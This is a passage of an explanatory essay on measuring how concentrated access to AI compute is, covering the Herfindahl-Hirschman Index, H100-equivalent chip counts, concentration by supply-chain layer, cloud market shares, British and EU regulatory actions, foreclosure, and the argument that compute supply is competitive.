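# Measuring the concentration of access to AI compute

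## What a concentration index measures and what AI compute is

AI compute is the computing capacity that specialised chips supply for AI research, training models and inference (running a finished model to answer requests). Building or operating a leading AI system requires a great deal of it. A concentration index condenses holders' shares into a single number, which is low when many small holders divide the total and high when a few hold most of it. The best known is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use when they review mergers. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to decide what counts as a share of compute and whose share it is.

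### The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

To compute the HHI, take each holder's percentage share of the total, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

That is the recipe in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, a short explanatory page. One holder with everything gives 100², or 10,000, and a crowd of tiny holders gives a number near zero. (Some authors write shares as fractions, so that their scale runs from 0 to 1. Multiplying by 10,000 converts it.)

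Suppose four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market. The squares of their shares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, so the HHI is 3,000. The largest firm contributes 53 percent of the index and the smallest about 3 percent. Doubling a share quadruples its contribution, so large holders dominate the result. When data are incomplete, errors in the large shares therefore matter most. Ten firms with 1 percent each add only 10 points in total, and an analyst who overlooks how they divide their tenth of the market makes only a small error. Mistaking a 40 percent share for 45 percent adds 425 points, before the other shares are reduced to keep the total at 100 percent.

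A score of 3,000 means little to most people on its own. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of firms, which is how many equal-sized firms would produce the same score. The economist Morris Adelman proposed this conversion in 1969, and Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses it to compare very different industries. By this measure, the market with the four firms above is about as concentrated as one with 3.3 equal-sized firms.

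Other powers would also give extra weight to large firms, but squaring the shares lets us read the index as a probability. Adajar, Berndt and Conti (2019), in *The Surprising Hybrid Pedigree of Measures of Diversity and Economic Concentration*, found this reading in ecology, where the same formula is called Simpson's index and gives the probability that two organisms picked at random from a habitat belong to the same species. If we pick two units of capacity at random, and independently, from the four-firm market, the chance that one firm holds both is 30 percent.

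Economists have another reason to use the HHI, which is its link to markups in Cournot's model of competition. In this model, rival firms each choose how much to produce, and the total determines the price. The average markup over marginal cost, weighted by firm size and expressed as a fraction of the price, then equals the HHI on its 0-to-1 scale divided by the elasticity of demand (how strongly buyers cut back when the price rises). With an HHI of 0.30 and an elasticity of 1.5, the average markup is 20 percent of the price. But the result holds only if firms sell the same good in the same market, and a good deal of AI compute is never offered for sale. Google and Meta, for instance, use much of theirs to run their own products.

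### Concentration ratios and the Gini coefficient

Two older measures are alternatives to the HHI. A concentration ratio is the combined share of the largest few holders, usually the top three, four or five. The Gini coefficient, often used to study income inequality, is 0 when all holders are the same size and approaches 1 when a tiny fraction of them holds nearly everything. The table compares the measures on four invented markets. The last two markets are adapted from an example in *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2020), a post on the blog Conversable Economist.

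| Shares (percent) | Top-four share | HHI | Effective number | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 100 | 3,000 | 3.3 | 0.25 |
| 50, three of 10, twenty of 1 | 80 | 2,820 | 3.5 | 0.68 |
| four of 20, twenty of 1 | 80 | 1,620 | 6.2 | 0.63 |

The bottom two markets have the same top-four share, although one has a dominant firm with half of all sales and the other has four equal leaders. Their HHIs differ by 1,200 points. The Gini coefficient has a different flaw as a measure of control. It correctly ranks the market of two equal firms as the least unequal of the four, but that market is also the most concentrated, as the HHI shows.

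*Measures of Concentration* (Rosenbluth, 1955) shows that the HHI on its 0-to-1 scale equals (c² + 1)/n, where n is the number of firms and c is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of firm sizes divided by their mean. For shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, c² is 0.2, so the HHI is 1.2/4, which is 0.30 again. Concentration therefore depends on both the number of firms and how unequal their sizes are, whereas the Gini coefficient measures only inequality. Rosenbluth pointed out that a complete monopoly has maximum concentration but no inequality, since the only firm is exactly as large as the average firm.

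The choice of measure matters less often than these constructed cases suggest. Rosenbluth ranked 26 American industries of 1947 by the asset shares of their largest one, two, three and four firms, and the rankings agreed closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.98. Some industries still changed places. The top three firms held a larger share of assets in cigarettes than in motor vehicles, but the single largest firm held a larger share in motor vehicles. Concentration ratios are also practical for compute because an analyst needs only the sizes of the largest holders and the total. The HHI can be estimated closely from the same data, provided that the uncounted holders are all small.

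### Origins, and the thresholds in American merger law

Albert Hirschman devised the measure in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) to find out how far a country's trade depended on a few partners, because a large partner could use that dependence as political leverage. His version took the square root of the sum of squares. Orris Herfindahl used the sum without the root in a 1950 dissertation on the American steel industry, and acknowledged Hirschman in a footnote. Rosenbluth credited Herfindahl alone in the 1955 chapter. He withdrew the attribution in 1961 with some embarrassment, too late to change what people called the index. Others were meanwhile calling it a Gini index. Hirschman described the confusion in a 1964 note, which Conversable Economist quotes.

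The best-known benchmark for the index comes from the Merger Guidelines that the U.S. Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2023. *Guideline 1* classifies a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The agencies presume that a merger may substantially lessen competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the market highly concentrated or gives the merged firm a share above 30 percent. The companies must then rebut the presumption. Merging firms with shares of a and b percent raises the HHI by 2ab. If the firms with 20 and 10 percent in the four-firm market merged, the HHI would rise to 3,400, an increase of 400 points, or four times the threshold.

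The threshold of 1,800 lies between the HHI of a market with six equal firms (1,667) and that of a market with five (2,000). It dates from the 1982 guidelines. The agencies raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and returned it to 1,800 in 2023, so a market whose HHI stayed at 2,000 would have been classified as highly concentrated in 2009, but not in 2011, and would be again now. The department's page also describes markets with an HHI between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated.

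These numbers stayed in force after the change of administration in 2025. On 18 February 2025 the heads of both agencies confirmed that they would keep the 2023 guidelines, as WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025) reported. The FTC chairman's main reason was stability for business, according to The Global Legal Post's *United States Market Insights*. Two announcements in early 2026 also left the HHI thresholds unchanged. One raised the dollar size at which companies must notify the government of a deal from $126.4 million to $133.9 million, according to Davis Polk's *2026 HSR Act jurisdictional thresholds, filing fees and interlocking director thresholds announced* (2026). The other opened a public inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, which is separate from the 2023 guidelines, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). In August 2026 Akimitsu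 was still measuring the AI industry against 1,800.

The benchmark comes from merger review and needs some care when applied to compute. The legal presumption covers mergers that raise concentration, so a company that reaches 40 percent of a market by building data centres does not trigger it, whatever the HHI. The agencies also have to argue for the boundaries of the market they apply the thresholds to, and that market contains products that buyers treat as substitutes. Rented compute could well qualify as such a product, since the guidelines' broad definition of products includes "access to assets". It is much less clear whether the world's whole stock of AI chips forms one market.

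### AI chips and the H100-equivalent

AI chips are processors that carry out enormous numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel, which is most of what training or running a large model involves. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips are the best known, but Google also designs its own, called TPUs, and Amazon designs Trainium. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 when it was released in 2022, and a frontier project needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. At that price, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.4 billion, excluding buildings, networking and electricity.

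A new chip can do many times the work of an old one, so counting chips can misstate shares of computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia made about half of the chips sold but over 66 percent of the computing capacity. Researchers therefore convert chips to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it as a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second divided by the same figure for one H100. An 8-bit operation is arithmetic on low-precision numbers, which take less time and memory to process and which developers now use widely. The H100 is the reference because it was the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

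Google's seventh-generation TPU (the TPUv7, also sold as TPU7x or Ironwood) shows how to convert a chip to H100e and how the conversion can go wrong. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists a peak of 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second. NVIDIA's datasheet for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion, but an asterisk marks that figure as "with sparsity", a technique for skipping zeros that occur in a regular pattern. Sparsity doubles the standard rate, as NVIDIA explains in its account of the chip's design, and a footnote in an earlier NVIDIA datasheet (2024) confirms that the figures are half as large without it. The H100's dense rate is therefore 1,979 trillion, and 4,614 divided by 1,979 is 2.33, so one TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e. An analyst who missed the asterisk would get 1.17 and count Google's newest chips at half their proper weight.

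Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates the world's cumulative stock of AI compute at more than 15 million H100e. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would be about 0.7 percent of that. The capacity added each quarter has doubled roughly every nine months since 2024. H100e is based on chips' rated specifications, and chips with equal ratings can perform differently at real work.

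### From designer to end user

Many companies help turn a chip design into the computing power behind a chatbot. Companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei design the chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all advanced AI chips, though Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain. TSMC depends on other suppliers. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the fast memory that goes into each package, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that etch the finest features. Assemblers then build the packaged chips into accelerator devices, and those devices into servers for data-centre racks, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes.

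The servers then go to an owner. Hyperscalers, the largest data-centre operators, own most of the world's AI compute. They are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, by some counts, Oracle. Newer and smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips are called neoclouds, and CoreWeave is the largest of them. A tenant rents capacity from an owner. The most prominent tenants are frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general models. According to Epoch AI, in early 2026 OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google, and neither owned more than a small part of the compute it used. End users pay for answers or for access to a model and never deal with the chips.

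Companies rarely have only one role. Google designs chips, owns a huge fleet, rents part of it to outside customers (including Anthropic), trains its Gemini models on another part, and runs its search and advertising systems on the rest. Meta owns a large fleet and rents more from Google and CoreWeave. Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and rents it out again to its own customers. Nvidia dominates chip design, but most of its chips end up in other companies' data centres. A table of designers' shares therefore measures something different from a table of owners' shares, even when both are labelled "AI compute".

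The word "access" is also ambiguous. It can mean the right to buy chips, to own them, to rent them, or to use what runs on them, and a company can have some of these without the others. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company can still rent capacity from a cloud outside China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had also brought capacity worth about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even companies with the right to buy may not get all the chips they want, and leaders at most of the major AI companies have complained about this.

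The owner of chips decides who uses them and can pledge them as security for loans. A tenant decides what to run for the length of the contract, and with enough capacity can train a frontier model without owning any chips. An end user with a subscription cannot train one, no matter how many questions the subscription covers. If the four firms with 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent are cloud companies, the HHI for owners is 3,000. The HHI for tenants of the same chips is 10,000 if one developer rents them all, and 10 if a thousand start-ups rent equal amounts.

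Published figures already vary in this way across the supply chain. Akimitsu applied the HHI to several layers of the AI industry and found about 1,150 for the use of frontier models, 1,410 for cloud infrastructure, 8,100 for the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory, and 10,000 for ASML's machines. The first two figures could support a claim that the industry is competitive, and the last a claim that it is a monopoly. The question of how concentrated access to AI compute is therefore needs to specify which kind of access, and for whom.

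One view is that AI compute is a concentrated market because a handful of companies dominate the design, manufacture and ownership of the chips. A second view is that the supply of compute is competitive and the index is misleading, because new sellers keep entering and market shares at one point in time are a poor measure of anyone's power over price. A third view is that what matters is who can direct large amounts of compute to frontier AI, regardless of who owns the chips or how active the rental market is.

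## The view that AI compute is a concentrated market

Competition authorities and many economists who study AI start by counting sellers. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reviewed the markets that supply AI compute, from chip design to cloud rental. It reported that these markets were highly concentrated, often with only a few suppliers at each level, that barriers to entry were high, and that demand often exceeded supply. When only a few firms sell something in short supply, they can charge far more than it costs them and choose whom to serve. Barriers to entry keep out new firms that would push prices down.

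Two years earlier the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, had called compute "profoundly monopolized at key points in the supply chain". In a 2025 paper that Akimitsu considers the most rigorous economic work of its kind, the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra give a reason to expect concentration to last: economies of scale and scope in compute, data and talent. A model that costs $1 billion to train costs $100 per customer with 10 million customers, but $10 with 100 million. The same chips, data and engineers can also improve a search engine or an office suite. A small developer with an equally good model has to recover the same training cost from fewer customers and products. Large developers have less of an advantage in inference, because every additional answer needs additional compute.

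### From market shares to prices

The link between the HHI and markups in Cournot's model takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose firm i sells qᵢ units at a constant cost of cᵢ each, all firms together sell Q, and the price P falls as Q rises. A firm that sells one more unit receives P for it, but also pushes the price down slightly on every unit it already sells. It stops expanding when what remains of the gain just covers the cost of the unit:

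P + P′qᵢ = cᵢ

Here P′ is the change in price when total sales rise by one unit, which is a negative number. Rearranging and dividing by P gives the firm's markup as a fraction of the price:

(P − cᵢ)/P = −P′qᵢ/P = sᵢ/ε

In this line sᵢ = qᵢ/Q is the firm's share and ε = −P/(P′Q) is the elasticity of demand. To get the average markup, weight each firm's markup by its share and add:

Σ sᵢ(P − cᵢ)/P = Σ sᵢ²/ε = HHI/ε

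Each firm's share is squared because it determines the firm's markup and is also the firm's weight in the average.

Suppose two clouds rent out identical compute, and the price per unit in dollars is 100 minus the total number of units they rent out. One cloud has costs of $10 per unit and the other $40. Solving the two conditions gives a price of $50, with the lower-cost cloud renting out 40 units and the higher-cost cloud 10. Their shares are 80 and 20 percent, so the HHI is 6,800, or 0.68 as a fraction. The elasticity at this price is 1. The markups are 80 and 20 percent of the price, and their share-weighted average is 68 percent, as the formula requires. If the higher-cost cloud closed, the other would rent out 45 units at $55, so even an inefficient rival with a fifth of the market was keeping the price $5 lower.

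The larger cloud in this example is large because its costs are low. Cases like this are one reason critics deny that market shares alone show market power.

Cournot's model suits compute better than many industries, since chip companies and clouds commit to capacity long before they sell it. The elasticity of demand is harder to estimate, and it affects markups as much as the HHI does. With an HHI of 1,410, the average markup is 14 percent of the price if the elasticity is 1, and 28 percent if it is 0.5. Elasticity is low when buyers feel they must have compute at almost any price, so a market with a moderate HHI can have large markups during a shortage.

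### Concentration by layer

Akimitsu measured concentration along the whole supply chain, from the models that people use back to the minerals in the chips. The table gives his figures for models, cloud and hardware, and adds the effective number of firms. He reports no concentration index for AI accelerators (AI chips), so that row uses the square of the largest share.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Effective number |
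|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one provider) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| AI accelerators | 86% (one firm) | at least 7,396 | at most 1.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

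One firm's 86 percent share of the accelerator market largely determines the market's HHI. The index would be 7,396 if countless small firms divided the remaining 14 percent, and 7,592 if one rival held all of it. However AMD and the others split the rest, the HHI is more than four times the American threshold of 1,800.

Akimitsu's other figures are minimums too, because he squares the shares of named firms and adds nothing for the rest of the market. In Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 29, 20 and 13 percent of the cloud market in the third quarter of 2025. The squares of those shares, 841, 400 and 169, add up to exactly his cloud figure of 1,410. Other cloud companies' sales count in the market total but add nothing to his index. Including them would raise it only slightly, because none of them is large.

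His main finding is that concentration rises upstream, from the user towards the raw materials. At the far end, where the holders are countries, China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chipmaking needs, for an index of 9,804. The rise is uneven, since design software and memory come before the finished accelerator in the chain but score lower. Electricity has no score because the constraint there is the wait to connect to the grid, which is about five years for a typical new American power plant. Still, both layers nearest the customer score below 1,800, and every hardware layer in the table scores above it.

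The low scores rest on weaker data than the high ones. ASML has a monopoly, so its score doesn't need to be estimated. Akimitsu measured model usage with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, and he calls this a proxy. Developers who use such a service want to switch between models, and people who use a chatbot's own app don't go through it, so the figure of 1,150 probably understates concentration. The cloud index measures revenue rather than installed compute, and it covers storage and databases as well as AI.

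Monopolies several steps back in the supply chain matter to buyers of compute partly because markups accumulate. Akimitsu cites a 1950 result by the economist Joseph Spengler, who showed that a chain of monopolies charges more and produces less than a single company that owns the whole chain. Suppose that a unit of compute costs $20 to produce and that demand is the same as in the two-cloud example. A single monopolist that made the chips and ran the cloud would charge $60 and sell 40 units. If one monopolist made the chips and another ran the cloud, the chipmaker would charge the cloud $60, the cloud would charge its customers $80, and sales would fall to 20 units.

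The effect of an input's price on a product's cost depends on the input's share of that cost. Epoch AI found that chips and computing time make up 54 to 62 percent of total spending at the leading AI companies whose spending it could break down, so a 10 percent rise in the price of compute would raise their costs by 5 or 6 percent. Gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that its price could double with hardly any effect on the cost of the chip, but production stops without it. China required export licences for the metal in 2023 and banned its sale to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu concludes that the danger upstream is losing the supply altogether, and that antitrust law offers little protection from it. Merger review cannot create a second lithography company or order a foreign government to sell.

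### Nvidia's position

Nvidia is the single firm with 86 percent of accelerators, according to analysts' estimates for 2025. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 70 percent and forecasts that it will fall. The two figures may measure different things, since Google makes chips mainly for its own data centres and earns little sales revenue from them. Nvidia's share of computing power, over 66 percent, is a separate measure. Even a 70 percent share would add 4,900 points to the index on its own, so the layer would be highly concentrated at either 70 or 86 percent.

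Software does much to protect this share. Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a platform the company introduced in the 2000s for its own hardware, and much AI code and expertise has built up around it. A competing chip therefore has to be cheap enough to offset the cost of rewriting and retesting that code. In 2023 the AI Now Institute judged the software for most specialised AI chips to be underdeveloped. The largest buyers can afford the cost of switching. Google runs its models on its own TPUs, and Anthropic rents large numbers of them. A small company with a few engineers is more likely to stay with Nvidia.

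Nvidia also has an advantage in networking. Training a large model spreads the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow connections leave expensive chips idle. Nvidia bought Mellanox, a maker of high-speed networking equipment, in 2020, and now sells chips, links and switches as one system. Customers benefit from parts that work well together, but a rival that has a good chip and no networking equipment must find matching equipment elsewhere or make its chip work with Nvidia's. The OECD lists bundling among the ways a powerful firm in this sector could put competitors at a disadvantage, though it presents this as a potential concern, not a finding.

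Nvidia and most of its rivals also compete for capacity at TSMC and the same three memory suppliers. According to Epoch AI, memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production in late 2025, when an executive at Micron called the shortage the worst mismatch of supply and demand in 25 years in the industry. During such a shortage, a designer cannot win much of the market with a better chip alone, because it also needs memory and packaging capacity that other companies may already have booked. Marciniak (2026) argues more generally in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that high fixed costs favour firms able to reserve scarce capacity years ahead. Nvidia sells the most AI chips, so it can place the largest orders with the least risk of being left with unsold stock.

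The main threat to Nvidia comes from its own customers. Tom's Hardware reports a forecast that shipments of custom chips, which companies design for their own workloads, will grow by 44.6 percent in 2026, against 16.1 percent for graphics chips on open sale. In the same forecast, servers with custom chips reach 27.8 percent of AI server shipments. This would lower the HHI for chip designers but would not reduce concentration further up the supply chain, because TSMC makes the custom chips too. The companies that gain would include Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which already lead the cloud market.

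### The cloud companies

Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle) accounted for around half of Nvidia's revenue from its flagship AI chips between 2023 and 2025. The AI chip market has one dominant seller and a few very large buyers, who can bargain harder than a start-up can.

The newest cloud revenue shares come from Synergy, as reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). They cover worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, which rose 55 percent in a year to $168 billion in the quarter.

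| Company | Q3 2025 (percent) | Q3 2026 (percent) | Contribution to HHI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | 29 | 26 | 676 |
| Microsoft | 20 | 19 | 361 |
| Google | 13 | 16 | 256 |
| Oracle | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Alibaba | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| SpaceX (including xAI) | – | 3 | 9 |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce | – | 2 each | 12 |

The contributions sum to 1,346, and a dozen companies with about 1 percent each would add only another 12 points. Counting only the top three, as Akimitsu did, the index fell from 1,410 to 1,293 in a year. Amazon's loss of three percentage points of market share would have lowered it further, but Google's gain offset part of the decline. The top three's combined share rose from 61 to 63 percent over the previous two years, then fell back to 61 percent. The cloud figures therefore do not show a steady increase in concentration.

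One argument for calling the market concentrated is that the index defines it too broadly. The index covers every kind of cloud service worldwide, but a hospital that must keep patient records in its own country, or a developer that needs 50,000 of the newest chips in one place, has far fewer suppliers to choose from. In a national market where two firms each held 35 percent, those two alone would contribute 2,450 points.

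Switching costs can also give each cloud more power over its existing customers than its market share suggests. Marciniak points out that a company that has built its data systems, security procedures and staff training around one cloud faces a large bill if it moves to another. If only one customer in ten could realistically move in a given year, the clouds would compete hard for that tenth and for new customers, but much less for everyone else. Each would then have something closer to a monopoly over its existing customers.

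Capital and custom chips also keep the largest clouds ahead. Marciniak describes a loop in which compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more compute. His article reviews other people's research and does not measure how strong the loop is. A cloud with its own chips avoids some of Nvidia's markup, so its costs are lower than those of a neocloud that buys everything from Nvidia. In Cournot's model, the firm with lower costs gets the larger market share.

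New companies do enter the market. SpaceX and Anthropic both joined Synergy's top ten for the first time in the third quarter of 2026. John Dinsdale, the firm's chief analyst, credits the new entrants with disrupting the market and bringing in investment, but he expects many of them to struggle to make a profit and some consolidation to follow. SpaceX and Anthropic are not typical start-ups, so their entry is weak evidence that an ordinary company could do the same.

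### The British and European cloud cases

Regulators in Britain and the European Union have acted against the two largest cloud providers, and in both cases they focused more on the difficulty of switching providers than on market shares.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British regulator, reviewed foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on) in 2023. According to Akimitsu, that review considered compute only as a barrier to entry. In October 2023, the CMA began a separate investigation of cloud services, which dealt with the infrastructure directly. In its final decision, in July 2025, it concluded that Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft both had significant market power. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Markets Authority published commitments by Amazon Web Services and Microsoft*, the CMA found that technical barriers and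 egress fees, which customers pay to take their data out of a cloud, made it harder to switch clouds or use several at once. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommends that the authority prioritize investigating whether both companies have "strategic market status", a designation that would let it impose rules on their conduct.

The CMA's board did not follow this advice. As the law firm Macfarlanes explained, the board declined to prioritise the investigations, pointing to changes the two companies had made since the decision. In March 2026 it accepted voluntary commitments on fees and technical compatibility, with a review after six months. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, reported in October that the review had found that both companies had dropped fees for customers who move their data to another provider, and had connected their data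 centres directly to competitors', starting with Google's. The CMA still wanted customers to be able to manage logins across clouds more easily and to move systems without extra obstacles. It plans another update in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full investigation.

The CMA has separately proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, including Windows and Office, with a final decision due by February 2027. If it does so, one of its early priorities would be the terms on which Microsoft licenses software to rival clouds. A company that can make its software more expensive to run on a competitor's cloud has an advantage that cloud revenue figures would not show. Microsoft disputes the proposal but welcomed the CMA's finding that its position in the cloud did not warrant a designation.

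The European Commission went further on 8 December 2026, when it designated AWS and Microsoft's Azure as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for the largest digital platforms (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). They are the first cloud services the law covers. They have six months to comply with its rules, which require them to let customers take their data elsewhere and switch between the software services offered in their clouds. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide annual turnover. A third investigation, into whether the law is suitable for regulating clouds, remains open.

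The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reported in June, when the Commission announced its preliminary findings, that neither cloud met the law's thresholds for users and revenue. According to Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*, the Commission instead used a qualitative assessment that considers size, lock-in and switching costs. The Commission found that proprietary technical features make it difficult for customers to leave.

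These cases support the view that the largest clouds have power over their customers. They offer less support for using the HHI to detect that power, because the market's worldwide index is below 1,800 and the authorities relied on evidence that the index does not include. The cases also concern cloud services in general, and a customer who cannot easily move a payroll database may still be able to rent AI chips from another provider.

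### Suppliers that compete with their customers

Besides charging high prices, a company that controls an essential input can deny it to competitors or supply them on worse terms, which is called foreclosure. Akimitsu takes the idea from the economists Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole, and regards foreclosure as the main way a concentrated layer gains power over the layers downstream. It matters for AI because many suppliers of compute also sell models. Google, for example, rents compute to Anthropic, which has no large fleet of its own, and Google's Gemini models compete with Anthropic's Claude models.

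A supplier gains from foreclosure only if the customers it wins from a rival bring in more profit than it loses by refusing to supply that rival. Suppose that a cloud makes a profit of $30 by renting compute to a rival developer. If it refuses, the rival has to turn customers away, and some of them choose the cloud's own model instead. If the cloud would make a profit of $100 when all of them switch, refusing is profitable if more than 30 percent do.

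Foreclosure costs the cloud less during a shortage. If other tenants are waiting, the cloud can turn the rival away and rent the same chips to someone else for the same $30. It loses almost nothing by refusing, so it gains even if very few of the rival's customers switch to it. Epoch AI still described demand for AI chips as greater than supply in November 2026. Offering older chips or a later delivery date, instead of refusing outright, can also be enough to hold back a developer that is racing to train its next model.

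A company with too few chips to meet demand has to ration them, whether or not it means to harm a competitor. In 2023, according to the AI Now Institute, Microsoft was reportedly rationing access to its hardware and had considered sharing servers with Oracle, while start-ups needed credits or contracts from the big technology companies to get compute at all. These reports show who allocated compute, but not that anyone used the shortage to weaken a rival.

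The HHI is poor at detecting foreclosure. It rises when two sellers in the same market merge. But when a cloud company buys a model developer that sells no cloud services, the index for cloud does not change, and neither does the index for models if the buyer had no models of its own. Yet the merged company now has a reason to favour its own developer over others. Marciniak adds that several competing models may all depend on the same cloud or chip supplier, so a model market with nine effective competitors could still rely on only three suppliers.

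Partnerships raise similar questions without a merger. Akimitsu cites a 2025 staff report by the U.S. Federal Trade Commission on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers and their effect on access to inputs such as computing power. The OECD warns that such deals can extend a firm's market power yet fall below the size thresholds for notifying the authorities. It advises regulators to check that the deals do not shut out rivals.

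Cloud providers also have reasons to treat competitors well. Amazon and Google both hold stakes in Anthropic, so they share in its success. Renting out compute is also a large business. Google's quarterly cloud revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, reaching $30.7 billion. A reputation for cutting off tenants would drive away customers who could go elsewhere. The OECD found in 2025 that its members had taken little enforcement action over AI compute, although some investigations were under way.

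## The view that compute supply is competitive and the index misleads

People who think the supply of compute is competitive pay less attention to market shares than to how many suppliers customers can choose from, whether new ones keep appearing, and what customers pay. The fullest statement of this view is *Compute for Gen AI* (2025), by the consultancy Copenhagen Economics. Amazon Web Services (AWS) commissioned the study, which came out in August, a month after the CMA concluded that AWS had significant market power. The consultancy says that its clients choose the question and that the findings are its own. It names its sources, so readers can check much of the evidence.

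### Suppliers, choice and prices

The study counts more than 100 companies that rent out AI chips, using a list by the research firm SemiAnalysis. They include the hyperscalers, neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Lambda, Crusoe and Nebius, and many small national providers. Another 48 companies sold Nvidia-based servers to customers who wanted to run their own.

A count of companies sets only a lower limit on concentration. With 100 providers the HHI cannot be below 100, but if three of them held 30 percent each and the other 97 shared the rest equally, it would be about 2,700. Copenhagen Economics has no market shares for AI compute alone, but it quotes an estimate that AWS, Microsoft and Google might account for nearly 96 percent of new AI projects in public clouds. Those shares would give an HHI of at least about 3,070. Projects vary greatly in size, so this is not an index of compute, but it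 suggests that most of the 100 providers were tiny. Copenhagen Economics also says in a footnote that it could not determine whether all the companies on its list offer services that buyers would treat as substitutes.

Buyers seem to use several sources. In a 2025 survey by Google Cloud, which the study cites, 93 percent of organisations drew on more than one source of compute for generative AI. That includes the 33 percent that combined their own servers with a single public cloud and the 60 percent that used two or more public clouds. Using two clouds is weaker evidence of competition than being able to move work between them. A company may train models on one cloud and keep its customer records on another, and be unable to switch away from either.

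The study's broadest price figure is a 74 percent fall since 2019, after inflation, in one unnamed leading cloud's price for a fixed amount of 32-bit arithmetic. Better chips could explain nearly all of that fall. According to the study, hardware performance per dollar improves by around 30 percent a year, which compounds to a 73 percent fall in the price of a fixed amount of computing over five years. A monopolist whose chips improved at that rate might also have cut its prices. Copenhagen Economics acknowledges that the data cannot separate the effect of competition from the effects of cheaper hardware and economies of scale.

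Rents for a single model of chip are better evidence, because the hardware stays the same. An hour on an H100 cost as much as $8 in 2023 and less than $2 in 2024. Neoclouds were undercutting the large clouds at the time, though often with a more basic service, and in 2025 AWS announced cuts of up to 45 percent on some of its Nvidia machines. Prices would fall this way if entrants forced established sellers to respond, but they would also fall if a shortage ended, and the $8 rents date from the rush for chips after the launch of ChatGPT.

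Copenhagen Economics expects competition to increase as demand moves away from training new models. Few cloud providers can supply the large clusters that training requires. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a particular task, needs fewer chips for less time. Inference can be spread over many sites, and some of it can run on a laptop or phone. Copenhagen Economics cites the research firm Gartner's forecast that more than 80 percent of the AI chips in data centres will be running inference by 2028, up from 40 percent in 2023. Models are also shrinking. In 2024 a Microsoft model with fewer than 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) passed a score on a standard knowledge test that had required a Google model with 540 billion parameters two years earlier.

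If each customer needs less compute, more suppliers are big enough to serve that customer. But people ask for more answers when answers become cheaper, so total demand for compute can still grow faster than suppliers can add capacity.

### New clouds and new chips

According to Copenhagen Economics, CoreWeave's revenue grew by an estimated 330 percent from 2023 to 2024 and Lambda's by 140 percent, compared with 19 percent for AWS. But a small company can grow by a large percentage while adding relatively little revenue. A firm that triples its sales from $1 billion adds $2 billion, while a firm with $100 billion in sales that grows by 19 percent adds $19 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave still had only 2 percent of the cloud market, although that market includes much besides AI.

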